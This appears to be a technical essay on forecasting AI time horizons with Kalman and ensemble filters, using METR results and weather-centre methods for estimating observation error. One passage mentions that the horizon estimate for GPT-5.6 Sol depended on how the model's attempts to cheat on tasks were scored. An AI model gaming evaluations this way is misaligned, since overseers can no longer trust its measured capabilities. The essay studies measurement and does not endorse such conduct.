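Many benchmarks have no human completion times. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimate them from AI models' results. They give each task a difficulty *b* and slope *a*, and each model an ability θ, so that the probability of success is σ(a(θ − b)). They fit these parameters to pass and fail results from METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, with about half of the model-task pairs missing.

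They then compared the fitted difficulties with the times humans took on METR's 170 tasks. A straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time had an R² of 0.81, and human time increased by a factor of 2.26 with each unit of difficulty. This line gives an estimated human time for an untimed task from its difficulty.

On the cybersecurity test Cybench, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the first human solver's time, but the R² was only 0.45, and the researchers had excluded tasks that no model solved. On SWE-bench Verified, which groups tasks into broad time bands, the estimates rose from band to band as they should. On both tests, the estimates were more accurate than those Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made from the task descriptions.

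BRIDGE would let a filter use many more benchmarks, but it would not add independent evidence about the human times, because its conversion is based on METR's. Liu and colleagues' explanation of why difficulty should follow the logarithm of time is also circular, because they assume that θ rises steadily and combine this with METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially. The 170 tasks are therefore the only evidence for their fitted line. An R² of 0.81 is strong evidence for a general trend, but over a range from seconds to many hours, the relationship could still include a flat stretch like the one Nguyen and Fithian found.

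| Operator | What has a difficulty | Source of the difficulty | Unit of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | Each benchmark | Scores of AI models | Set by convention |
| METR | Each task | Human completion time | Hours |
| Nguyen and Fithian | Each task | AI results, human time and task family | Set by convention, converted to hours by a curve |
| BRIDGE | Each task | AI results | Set by convention, converted to hours by a straight line |

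### Saturated tests

All four operators flatten at the top, where a large gain in capability adds little to the score. In the earlier example, a horizon of 4 hours corresponded to a score of 76%. Horizons of 8, 16 and 32 hours would correspond to 89%, 95% and 98%.

Suppose a test has 100 independent items and a model has the same probability *p* of solving each one. The variance of its score is p(1 − p)/100. The slope of the logistic curve at that point is p(1 − p), so dividing the standard error of the score by the slope gives the standard error in log-odds:

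1/√(100p(1 − p))

The last column of the table gives the gain for a forecast whose own standard error is 0.5 in log-odds.

| Score | Standard error of the score | Standard error in log-odds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| 95% | 2.2 points | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 99% | 1 point | 1.0 | 0.20 |

Scores near the top of a test are more precise, but the curve relating scores to capability flattens faster than precision improves, so the capability estimates are less precise. Measuring capability as precisely at a score of 99% as at 50% would take about 2,500 items instead of 100.

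Real tests are worse than this because the items are not independent and some have wrong answer keys. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Repeating a task therefore adds less information than the same number of independent attempts would. Wrong keys lower the maximum score. If 2 of 100 keys are wrong, a model that scores 97% has solved 97 of the 98 valid items, and its log-odds are 4.6. An operator that did not account for the wrong keys would give 3.5.

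METR's test saturates gradually because its tasks vary in length. The information in one attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of success. For a model with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, p(1 − p) is 0.25 on a 16-hour task, 0.13 on a one-hour task and 0.03 on a four-minute task. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. Most of the evidence for a horizon that long therefore came from shorter tasks and depended on the assumed curve relating success to task length.

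### Readings beyond the measurable range

A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so the formula for the standard error fails. The chance of solving 100 independent items out of 100 is 0.6% if the true success rate is 95%, 37% if it is 99% and 90% if it is 99.9%. A perfect score is therefore strong evidence against low capability, but it hardly helps to distinguish between high levels. The forecaster should enter it as a censored observation, which records only that the value is "at least this much".

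METR's time horizons need the same treatment. METR published its warning about measurements above 16 hours alongside a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose time horizon The Decoder reports as at least 16 hours. The forecaster can use this result with a particle filter, which weights each ensemble member by the probability that its state would produce a measurement of 16 hours or more. Members with fast growth are more likely to produce such a measurement, so the weighting also raises the estimated growth rate.

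Suppose the standard deviation is one doubling for the forecast and half a doubling for the measurement error. The table shows the horizon at the updated mean level for two forecasts.

| Treatment of the reading | Forecast of 11.3 hours | Forecast of 64 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 11.3 hours | 64 hours |
| Entered as exactly 16 hours | 14.9 hours | 21.1 hours |
| Entered as at least 16 hours | 22.4 hours | 67.4 hours |

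Entering the limit as an exact value distorts the estimate most when the forecast is high. It cuts the 64-hour forecast to a third of its value, even though that forecast already implied a reading above 16 hours. As AI improved further, every new model would still be recorded at 16 hours, and the filter would show no further progress. Entering the limit as a minimum instead raises the low forecast and leaves the high one almost unchanged. It also leaves more uncertainty, with a remaining standard deviation of 0.65 doublings for the low forecast, compared with 0.45 for an exact reading.

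The rule also limits the influence of very high estimates. METR (2026) obtained about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts to cheat. The 95% interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. The forecaster still has to choose how to score those attempts, but either of the two higher estimates would be recorded as "at least 16 hours", so the filter's estimate could not jump to 270 hours. The 16-hour limit applies to one set of tasks, and the far longer tasks that METR added in November need a separate limit.

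### Using the transcripts of a saturated test

Two models with perfect scores may still have solved the problems differently. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) investigates whether those differences reveal capability. The researchers used tests in science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity, and counted an item as saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved it. They then tried to predict newer models' performance on the harder items using only transcripts of correct solutions to the saturated ones.

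The best method was to have an AI judge compare two transcripts at a time. Its mean squared error was 0.26 on the capability scale, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. The baseline was easy to beat because it gave every new model the average capability of the previous half-year's models, with no allowance for growth. A filter already forecasts the trend, so transcripts would improve its estimates by less. Judging was significantly better than the baseline only in programming and cybersecurity.

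The method also failed when a new type of model appeared. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models, released in early 2025, by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the models' reasoning from the judge reduced the squared error by only about half. A filter that used the usual error of 0.26 as *R* would have given these estimates a high weight and missed much of a real jump in ability. Transcript comparisons could be a useful extra measurement, but the forecaster should assume a larger error whenever a new type of model appears.

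### Does the growth rate depend on the scale?

Some critics argue that test scores can only rank models. A higher score usually means a better model, but the same gain in score may not always reflect the same gain in capability. If they are right, a statement such as "capability is growing twice as fast" depends on the scale the forecaster chose.

The mathematics supports them. In Epoch's formula, define a new capability K = e^C and a new difficulty E = e^D. The formula becomes

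score = K^α/(K^α + E^α)

which predicts exactly the same scores. If *C* rises by a steady 0.55 a year, *K* grows by 73% a year. Progress is linear on one scale and exponential on the other, and no test result can favour either. Epoch's scale has equal steps only because its researchers assumed the logistic curve for every benchmark.

An advance in time horizon can look large in hours but small in doublings. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) added more hours than all previous progress combined. But it was 1.3 doublings, compared with 6.2 from GPT-4 (4 minutes) to Opus 4.5.

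The objection applies less to forecasts of test results. If a forecaster changes the scale and rewrites the trend model and the operator to match, every predicted score stays the same. In practice, people choose a scale and then assume steady growth on it, which makes the scale part of the trend model. Forecasters can test that assumption against data. If the horizon has risen from 6 to 12 hours in four months, steady growth in hours gives 30 hours a year later, and steady doubling gives 96. These forecasts are 1.7 doublings apart, so a test with enough long tasks could show which was closer.

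An apparent acceleration is harder to interpret. The ratio of 1.9 that METR found at Anthropic would shrink to 1 on a scale that compressed the highest levels. Comparing developers is one check. If the scale causes the apparent acceleration, every developer's models should seem to speed up on reaching the same level, whatever the date. If AI is speeding up research at one company, the change should begin at a particular date and mainly affect that company. METR's lower ratio for all developers, 1.4, is consistent with a change at Anthropic, but other developers may have had fewer models at the levels where the scale is stretched.

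Defenders of the time horizon reply that human time is a natural unit. METR (2026) described the horizon as an amount of serial human labour, but warned that many people overstate its precision. Two hours of labour are twice as much as one, whatever curve anyone fits to AI results, so "the horizon doubled" has a definite meaning. But the doublings need not be equal steps for an AI, and on METR's tasks the steps between 2 and 30 minutes were much smaller than the others.

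Human time is also a weaker guide to difficulty on other kinds of work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whether AI agents can operate ordinary computer programs. Of the tasks that would take a skilled person more than two hours, 76% were hard for agents, but so were 44% of those that would take less than half an hour. The agents took more steps on longer tasks, but they also failed on many short ones because they had trouble perceiving the screen and interacting with it. AI models are also weak at judgement. In METR's November tests, they designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

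Time horizons are therefore best compared within one kind of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons between 50 and 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and software, with doubling times from 2 to 6 months. If a filter put all these results on one scale of hours, a change in the mix of tests would register as a change in capability over time. Giving each field its own level in the filter avoids this. If the fields' growth rates are correlated, a result in one field can still correct the forecast for another.

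## A worked revision of a time-horizon forecast

METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are enough data to run one full cycle of a filter. This forecast is an illustration that nobody published at the time, and its settings are round numbers close to what METR's data suggested. The state is the level and growth rate of the time horizon, with growth now measured in doublings per month.

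### The forecast for February 2026

The example starts in November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5.

| Quantity | Starting value | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | log₂ 5 = 2.32 (5 hours) | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Growth rate | 0.18 doublings a month | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Process noise in the level over 2.5 months | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

The starting level agrees with METR's two estimates for Opus 4.5, 289 minutes on its old tasks and 320 on its new ones. The intervals around those estimates imply standard deviations of 0.90 and 0.54 doublings, so a starting standard deviation of 0.6 is reasonable. A growth rate of 0.18 doublings a month means a doubling time of 5.6 months, close to the 165 days that METR found on its old tasks for models released since 2023.

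The standard deviation of the growth rate is harder to defend. On the same set of old tasks, the horizons of models released since 2024 doubled every 109 days, or 0.28 doublings a month. That rate is two standard deviations above the starting value, so a standard deviation of 0.05 is probably too small. The process noise is only an assumption that the level could deviate from the trend by about 23% in either direction.

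Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The forecast for that date is:

- level: 2.32 + 2.5 × 0.18 = 2.77, or 6.8 hours
- variance of the level: 0.36 + 2.5² × 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.466
- covariance of the level and the growth rate: 2.5 × 0.0025 = 0.00625
- variance of the growth rate: 0.0025, as before

The 95% range for the horizon is 2.7 to 17 hours. A complete filter would also have used the result for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released between the two Claude models. The example omits it so that there is only one correction.

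### Correcting the forecast

METR measured the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5 to 66 hours. For a Gaussian error on a log₂ scale, a 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation is (log₂ 66 − log₂ 5)/3.92 = 0.95 doublings and the error variance is 0.90. Using the more exact lower bound of 5.3 hours would give a variance of 0.86 and the same revised horizon to one decimal place.

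The correction then takes six lines:

- innovation: log₂ 12 − 2.77 = 3.58 − 2.77 = 0.81
- gain for the level: 0.466/(0.466 + 0.90) = 0.34
- revised level: 2.77 + 0.34 × 0.81 = 3.05, or 8.3 hours
- gain for the growth rate: 0.00625/(0.466 + 0.90) = 0.0046
- revised growth rate: 0.18 + 0.0046 × 0.81 = 0.184 a month, a doubling time of 5.4 months
- revised variance of the level: (1 − 0.34) × 0.466 = 0.31

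The reading was 76% above the forecast, but it raised the estimate by only 21%. With the assumed errors, about half of all readings would miss the forecast by at least this much, so this one gives little reason for a larger revision. The 95% range is now 3.9 to 18 hours, with the lower end up by more than an hour and the upper end almost unchanged.

The growth-rate estimate barely changes because the example starts with little uncertainty about it. That uncertainty contributes only 0.016 of the forecast variance of 0.466, so the filter assigns most of the innovation to an error in the reading, a wrong starting level or process noise.

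### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of this table changes one input and repeats the calculation.

| Change | Gain for the level | Revised horizon | Revised doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 8.3 hours | 5.4 months |
| Error variance of the reading 0.1 instead of 0.90 | 0.82 | 10.9 hours | 5.3 months |
| Standard deviation of growth 0.15 instead of 0.05 | 0.40 | 8.5 hours | 4.7 months |
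| Reading of 14.5 hours (6 to 98), as first published | 0.31 | 8.6 hours | 5.4 months |

An error variance of 0.1 would correspond to an interval of about 8 to 18 hours, far narrower than METR's. The filter then gives most of the weight to the new reading, and the horizon rises by 59% instead of 21%. The doubling time still hardly changes, because the forecaster started out almost certain of the growth rate.

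Tripling the standard deviation of growth instead leaves the horizon nearly the same as before, but the doubling time falls by most of a month. Growth now contributes 0.141 of the forecast variance of 0.591, so the filter attributes more of the innovation to growth. Someone checking only the revised horizon would miss the change in doubling time, which matters more the further ahead the forecast runs.

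The calculation also treats METR's interval as symmetrical in doublings, but it extends 1.3 doublings below the reading and 2.5 above. If the forecaster takes the interval as the likely range of the true horizon, the lower side matters most because the forecast lies below the reading. Using that side alone gives an error variance of 0.42 and a most probable horizon of 9.2 hours.

Another simplification, treating the errors in the forecast and the reading as independent, has the opposite effect. METR tested both Claude models on largely the same tasks, so a selection of tasks that inflated one model's measured horizon probably inflated the other's. The reading then repeats some of the error already in the forecast and should get less weight. If the two errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best gain would be 0.23 and the revised horizon would be 7.8 hours.

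### METR's correction and the other possible readings

METR first published a time horizon of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval that Aigazine gives as 6 to nearly 98 hours. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the curve fitting, which lowered the estimate by 17% to 11 hours 59 minutes.

METR explained that its fitting program had made every fitted curve too shallow by subtracting a penalty equal to the square of the slope, a technique called regularisation. This made the horizon too high for strong models such as Opus 4.6 and tended to make it too low for weak models, which failed most tasks. METR kept the penalty but reduced its relative weight 10,000-fold, so it now has no practical effect.

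The mistake made the first reading 21% higher than the corrected one, but it raised the revised horizon by only 4%. The gain reduces any error in the reading, and the first reading's wider interval made the gain smaller.

A forecaster who has already used the wrong reading should return to the stored forecast of 6.8 hours and redo the correction with the 12-hour reading. Entering 12 hours as an additional reading would count the same test twice and raise the estimate from 8.6 to 9.4 hours, even though METR had lowered its figure. If the corrected program also changes the figure for Opus 4.5, the forecaster has to redo the calculation from the beginning.

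Other choices matter more than this mistake. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and removing them reduces Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, but changes most other models' horizons by only 5–10%. The drop comes almost entirely from public research-engineering tasks. Opus 4.6 always solved one that Opus 4.5 had always failed, and its success rate on three others was 86–100%, up from 25–50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the successes were legitimate. The drop therefore isn't evidence of cheating, but it shows how much a few tasks can influence the result.

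The human completion times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. By METR's analysis, 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. These errors probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To gauge the effect, METR added noise to the times, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to times without noise. This gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, though METR stressed that the result was very uncertain.

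The next table keeps the error variance at 0.90 and the starting level at 5 hours, although some of these analyses would also change the figure for Opus 4.5.

| Analysis of the Opus 4.6 results | Reading | Revised horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected figure | 12 hours | 8.3 hours |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 7.1 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 6.9 hours |
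| Private tasks, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 6.3 hours |

The last reading would lower the forecast instead of raising it. All these analyses use the same test of the same model, so whether Opus 4.6 was ahead of the trend depends partly on how METR processes the results. Another reasonable adjustment increases the horizon. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. Raising both Claude models' horizons by the same percentage would leave the innovation unchanged and raise the forecast and the revised estimate together.

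Lee reports that METR's David Rein stressed that the Opus 4.6 result was very noisy. Joel Becker, also of METR, told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the original reading of 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. With the interval first published, the filter would turn those two readings into revised horizons of 7.2 and 9.5 hours, reducing a 2.5-fold difference to a 1.3-fold one.

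### The same correction with 100 ensemble members

To repeat the update with an ensemble, the forecaster draws 100 members from the distributions above, each with a starting level and a growth rate. The filter moves each member forward 2.5 months with separate process noise, then corrects each one with a separate copy of the reading. The table shows three possible members, updated with the exact gains of 0.34 and 0.0046.

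| | Member A | Member B | Member C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 2.90 | 1.80 | 2.50 |
| Growth rate | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Process noise | −0.10 | +0.20 | +0.30 |
| Forecast level | 3.33 (10.0 hours) | 2.38 (5.2 hours) | 3.28 (9.7 hours) |
| Copy of the reading | 4.09 (17.0 hours) | 2.69 (6.4 hours) | 2.79 (6.9 hours) |
| Revised level | 3.58 (12.0 hours) | 2.48 (5.6 hours) | 3.11 (8.6 hours) |
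| Revised growth rate | 0.213 | 0.151 | 0.188 |

Member C moves down because its copy of the reading is lower than its forecast. The revised estimate is the mean of all 100 members.

In a real run, the gains would be calculated from the members' spread, so they would differ slightly each time. With 100 members, the gain for the level would typically be between 0.31 and 0.37, and the revised horizon would fall between 7.9 and 8.6 hours in about two thirds of runs. This sampling error is small compared with the uncertainty in the horizon.

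The correction to the growth rate is less reliable. The true correlation between level and growth in the forecast is only 0.18, and 100 ensemble members are too few to estimate it well. In about 3% of runs the sample correlation would be negative, so a reading above the forecast would lower the estimated growth rate. With 100,000 members, the sampling errors would be about 32 times smaller.

In this example, the ensemble has no advantage over the exact equations. It becomes useful when the forecaster replaces the straight-line trend with several competing trend models, or predicts test scores through a nonlinear observation operator.

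### The same correction by nudging

Nudging with a fixed gain of 0.34 also moves the level to 2.77 + 0.34 × 0.81 = 3.05, or 8.3 hours. The growth rate stays at 0.18 because nudging uses the reading to correct only the level. The two methods give almost the same result so far, but only because the nudging gain was set to the value the filter had calculated.

Suppose the next reading, taken three months later on a test with enough long tasks to measure it, is a horizon of 40 hours. Both methods forecast about 12 hours for that date. If process noise grows in proportion to time, the filter's forecast variance is 0.46, almost the same as before.

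| Error variance of the second reading | Filter's gain | Filter's revised horizon | Nudging's revised horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, as for Opus 4.6 | 0.34 | 18 hours | 18 hours |
| 6.2, about what METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol implies | 0.07 | 13 hours | 18 hours |

If the second reading is as precise as the first, the methods still agree. If it is much noisier, the filter barely changes the forecast, while nudging raises the horizon by half. The expected error variance after nudging would be 0.66² × 0.46 + 0.34² × 6.2 = 0.92, double the uncorrected forecast's 0.46. A forecaster could avoid this by lowering the nudging coefficient for noisy readings, but choosing the coefficient would require an estimate of the reading's error, which the filter also requires.

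### The forecast for November 2026

With no further corrections, the revised state projects a level of 3.05 + 9 × 0.184 = 4.70, or 26 hours, nine months after the Opus 4.6 reading. The variance of this forecast is 0.91, with 0.31 from the revised level, 0.07 from the covariance, 0.20 from the growth rate and 0.32 from process noise. The standard deviation is therefore 0.95 doublings.

The table compares the forecasts with the horizon of about one work week (taken as 40 hours) in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Faisal names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that reached that horizon.

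| Forecast | Median for November 2026 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 forecast, never corrected | 21 hours | 5 to 88 hours |
| Corrected with the original settings | 26 hours | 7 to 95 hours |
| Error variance of the reading 0.1 | 35 hours | 12 to 103 hours |
| Standard deviation of growth 0.15 | 32 hours | 3 to 327 hours |
| First published reading | 27 hours | 7 to 100 hours |
| Nudging | 25 hours | None |

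The correction moved the median from 21 to 26 hours, closer to the outcome. The outcome was still 1.5 times the corrected median, but it was well within the range, at 0.65 standard deviations above the middle. A result of 300 hours would have been strong evidence against the original settings.

One result cannot identify the best settings, however. The forecast with more uncertain growth has a median closer to 40 hours, but it spread its probability over a much wider range, so the outcome was about 1.5 times as probable under the original settings. Setting the error variance to 0.1 raised the probability by about another factor of 1.5, although 0.1 is far too small given METR's own interval. A forecaster who chose settings by this result alone would therefore choose the 0.1 variance, which has the least support. A ratio of 1.5 is also weak evidence, and any error in METR's November figure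 weakens it further.

The growth rate is more concerning. METR's new doubling time of 3.6 months corresponds to 0.28 doublings a month, nearly two standard deviations above the filter's estimate of 0.184. The older data for models released since 2024 had already suggested a rate of about 0.28. Both comparisons suggest that the example's prior put too much weight on slow growth.

Extending the November trend backwards also gives a rough check on the Opus 4.6 reading. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon of 40 hours in November implies about 7 hours in February, closer to the filter's 8.3 hours than to METR's 12. This would fit METR's reading being too high, but the gap might also come from METR's new tasks, since most of their human times are estimates, as Faisal notes.

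## Checking whether the assumed observation errors are right

In the worked example, lowering *R*, the assumed error variance of METR's reading, from 0.90 to 0.1 raised the revised horizon from 8.3 to 10.9 hours. Weather centres also have to choose *R*, and they can't measure it directly because nobody knows the true state. In *Observation errors*, a lecture at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), Bormann (2026) explains that centres estimate it either by adding up the known sources of error or by studying the innovations.

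### Representation error

A barometer in the eye of a tropical cyclone measures the pressure at one point, but a weather model has a single pressure for a box many kilometres wide, so even a perfect barometer would read well below the model's value. Meteorologists call this mismatch between what an instrument samples and what the model's variable means *representation error*. *On the representation error in data assimilation* (Janjić, Bormann and colleagues, 2018) also includes errors in the observation operator and in data processing under this term. *R* is the variance of the instrument's own error plus the variance of the representation error.

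Representation error can be much larger than instrument error, and it changes with conditions. *Enhancing the exploitation of all-sky microwave sensors at ECMWF* (Steele, Bormann and colleagues, 2025) examines a satellite instrument that uses microwaves to measure temperature and humidity. The weather model often puts clouds in slightly the wrong place, so the readings disagree with it most in cloudy areas. For one humidity channel over the ocean, the assumed standard error rises from 2.1 kelvin in clear air to 27 kelvin in thick cloud. With a forecast error of 2 kelvin in both cases, the gain would fall from 0.48 to 0.005.

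Ignoring representation error can distort the estimated state. Janjić and colleagues describe an attempt to estimate carbon monoxide emissions in France from 80 monitoring stations, using a model with a resolution of 25 kilometres. Stations near cities and factories recorded sharp peaks that the model could not reproduce, so the assimilation compensated by overestimating emissions. Estimating a separate factor for local sources at each station, together with the emissions, greatly reduced the bias and improved the forecasts.

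### What the innovations should look like

An innovation is the observation error minus the error in the predicted measurement. If the model, the observation operator and the assumed errors are all correct, the innovations should

- average zero
- be uncorrelated in time
- have variance HPHᵀ + R.

The innovations, which are the measurements minus the forecasts, average zero if neither the forecast nor the measurement is biased. If the filter's gain is right, they are also uncorrelated in time, because the filter has already used everything in the earlier readings that helps predict the next one. A run of positive innovations suggests that the filter corrects too little or that its growth rate is too low, while alternating signs suggest that it corrects too much. The variance of the innovations is the sum of the forecast and measurement error variances because the two errors are independent.

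To combine readings of different quality, the forecaster divides each innovation by its predicted standard deviation. The result is the *normalised innovation*, and its square should average 1. For Claude Opus 4.6, the innovation was 0.81 doublings and the predicted variance was 1.37, so the normalised innovation was 0.69. If the squares averaged 4 over many readings, the actual errors would be about twice as large as assumed.

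### The Desroziers identity

*Diagnosis of observation, background, and analysis error statistics in observation space* (Desroziers, Berre and colleagues, 2005) derived a check that takes almost no extra computation, because it uses only numbers the centre already has after each update. The check multiplies the observation minus the revised estimate by the observation minus the forecast, and averages this product over many observations. The average should equal *R*.

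For a single measured quantity the proof takes two steps. The revised estimate has moved a fraction *K* of the way to the observation, so the observation minus the revised estimate is (1 − K) times the innovation. The average product is therefore (1 − K) times the average squared innovation, or

R/(P + R) × (P + R) = R

The identity holds if the update is linear, the forecast and observation errors are unbiased and uncorrelated with each other, and the filter has used the correct *P* and *R*. The centre is still trying to find *R*, but a wrong starting value can lead to a better one. Suppose the thermometer from the earlier example has a true error variance of 9, the forecaster assumes 1, and the forecast variance of 3.33 is correct. The average product is then 1/4.33 × 12.33, or 2.8. Repeating the calculation with 2.8 as the assumed variance gives 5.7, and further repetitions give 7.8 and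 8.6, approaching the true value of 9.

This works only because *P* was right. If the forecaster re-estimates *P* and *R* together, the first step gives 9.5 for *P* and 2.8 for *R*, and further steps don't change either value. The two variances now add up to the correct 12.33, so the innovations show no sign of a problem, but the gain is still 0.77 instead of 0.27. Janjić and colleagues warn against updating both at once for this reason.

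### A test on satellite data at ECMWF

An estimate of *R* that passes these checks can still make forecasts worse. In *Enhancing the impact of IASI observations*, Bormann, Bonavita and colleagues (2015) re-estimated the errors of IASI, an infrared instrument on European satellites. ECMWF used up to 191 of its channels and assumed standard errors 1.5 to 8 times as large as the new estimates. The researchers ran the forecasting system on data from February to May 2014, multiplying the new estimates by factors from 1 to 4. They judged each run by how closely its short-range forecasts matched observations from other instruments. The table gives the results for temperature and humidity in the lower atmosphere.

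| Assumption about errors in different channels | Estimated errors used unchanged | Best multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Worse than leaving IASI out | 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Correlated, as estimated | Mostly no clear harm | About 1.75 |

Many channels share errors. An undetected cloud, for example, affects them all. If two readings each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of their average is 0.9. A filter that treats the errors as independent uses 0.5 and gives the pair too much weight. Multiplying the assumed errors by a factor greater than 1 partly corrects this. The results were less consistent higher in the atmosphere, and the unchanged, independent errors did best when checked against balloon measurements in the northern stratosphere.

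The best multipliers made the assumed errors larger than the spread of the innovations. The true observation errors cannot be that large, because the innovations also contain forecast error. The most useful *R* in a simplified system may therefore differ from the true *R*.

A forecaster who is unsure of *R* should choose a larger value. Bormann shows that if the forecast variance is right, overestimating the observation error never makes the revised estimate worse than the forecast, but underestimating it can. If the thermometer's true error variance is 1 and the forecaster enters 9, the revised estimate has an error variance of 1.8, which is worse than the best possible 0.77 but still better than the forecast's 3.33. The opposite mistake, entering 1 when the true variance is 9, gave 5.5. An AI forecaster who overestimates *R* will be slow to notice an acceleration, but will still do better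 on average than one who ignores the readings.

### Gross errors

The Kalman gain does not depend on the size of the innovation, so a broken thermometer that reads 30 °C too high gets the same weight as a working one. Weather centres therefore reject or discount readings that are implausibly far from what they expect. For the microwave instrument, Steele and colleagues start with a probability *A* that a reading's error does not come from the assumed Gaussian distribution. *A* ranges from 0.05 for channels that clouds hardly affect to 0.50 for the most sensitive ones. If the reading is *z* standard errors from the current estimate, its weight is multiplied by

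e^(−z²/2)/(γ + e^(−z²/2)), where γ = A√(2π)/(10(1 − A))

| Distance in standard errors | Multiplier if A = 0.05 | Multiplier if A = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

A real jump in AI capability would look like a gross error under this rule. Weather centres can compare a suspicious reading with nearby ones, but an AI forecaster may wait months for another measurement. It is safer to look for a fault in the measurement itself, such as the curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026, and to keep the reading if there is no fault.

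### Rank histograms

An ensemble allows a check that does not require Gaussian errors. The forecaster adds a random observation error to each member's predicted measurement, sorts the results, and notes where the actual measurement falls among them. With nine members there are ten possible places, and if the spread is right, each is equally likely. A chart of how often the measurement falls in each place over many observations is called a *rank histogram*.

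If measurements fall outside the range of the ensemble members too often, the histogram is U-shaped and the predicted spread is probably too narrow. A hump in the middle means the spread is too wide, and a slope means the forecasts are biased. A bias that is sometimes positive and sometimes negative can also produce a U shape, so the histogram shows that something is wrong but not what caused it.

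### Bias correction and anchor observations

Satellite instruments often have biases that vary with the viewing angle and the air below. Weather centres estimate these biases together with the weather. For the microwave instrument, ECMWF's correction includes a constant, four terms that depend on the thickness of atmospheric layers, and a curve for the scanning angle.

A persistent nonzero average innovation can come from the instrument or from the model. Suppose a satellite reads 2 °C too high and the forecast is 1 °C too high. The average innovation is 1 °C, so the centre subtracts 1 °C from the satellite readings. The corrected readings agree with the forecast, but both are still 1 °C too high.

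Centres limit this problem with *anchor observations*, trusted measurements that they leave uncorrected. ECMWF's *observation bias*, a set of lecture slides, lists weather balloons and radio occultation, which measures how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites. But anchors have less influence when there are more corrected observations. In the example, if the forecast, one accurate balloon and one corrected satellite get equal weight, the revised estimate is 0.67 °C too high. With nine corrected satellites, it is 0.91 °C too high. Eyre (2023) found the same effect in a single-variable system. When the model was biased, correcting a larger share of the observations moved the estimate away from the anchor.

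ECMWF's *Constrained adaptive bias correction for satellite radiance assimilation* (2016) reports that corrections had drifted over time where the model had a significant bias, and tests a penalty on large corrections as a remedy. In experiments with the Lorenz96 equations, Francis (2023) found that correcting only the observations worked well with a biased model if the anchors were precise. Correcting both the observations and the model worked reasonably well even with imprecise anchors.

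If every instrument has the same bias, none can serve as an anchor, and the innovations may not reveal the bias. In the earlier example, the innovations average zero again once the temperature estimate has absorbed the thermometer's 2 °C bias. A constant error in METR's human completion times would be just as hard to detect.

### Separating forecast error from observation error

The innovations have a variance of 4.33 when the forecast variance is 3.33 and the observation variance is 1, and also when those two values are swapped. The right gain is 0.77 in the first case and 0.23 in the second, so the forecaster needs more information than the spread of the innovations to tell the two cases apart.

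Weather centres can estimate *R* by comparing innovations at nearby sites. Forecast errors at neighbouring places tend to be similar, while errors in separate instruments often are not, so the covariance between innovations at two nearby sites is roughly the forecast error variance. Subtracting it from the innovation variance gives an estimate of *R*. This fails if the observation errors are also similar at nearby places. Bhatt, Bonavita and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial observation‐error correlations for AMSU‐A in all‐sky assimilation*, found that errors in another microwave instrument were correlated over 75 to 125 kilometres for lower-atmosphere channels over land. Centres discard many readings to avoid counting such errors repeatedly, and ECMWF uses only about 40 to 50% of that instrument's data, according to Bhatt (2026).

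With three instruments that measure the same quantity, we can estimate each one's error variance without a forecast. Suppose the differences between thermometers A and B have a variance of 5, those between A and C 10, and those between B and C 13. If the errors are independent, each of these variances is the sum of the two thermometers' error variances, so A's is (5 + 10 − 13)/2 = 1, B's is 4 and C's is 9. This method can't detect an error that all three share, because it cancels out of every difference.

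The correlation between successive innovations provides another check. If the model carries the level forward unchanged and the observation errors are independent, this correlation equals the correct gain minus the gain the filter used. Suppose the forecaster in the worked example had swapped the two variances, so that the true forecast variance was 0.90 and the true observation variance was 0.466. The squared normalised innovations would still average 1, but the correct gain would be 0.66 instead of 0.34, and successive innovations would have a correlation of about 0.32.

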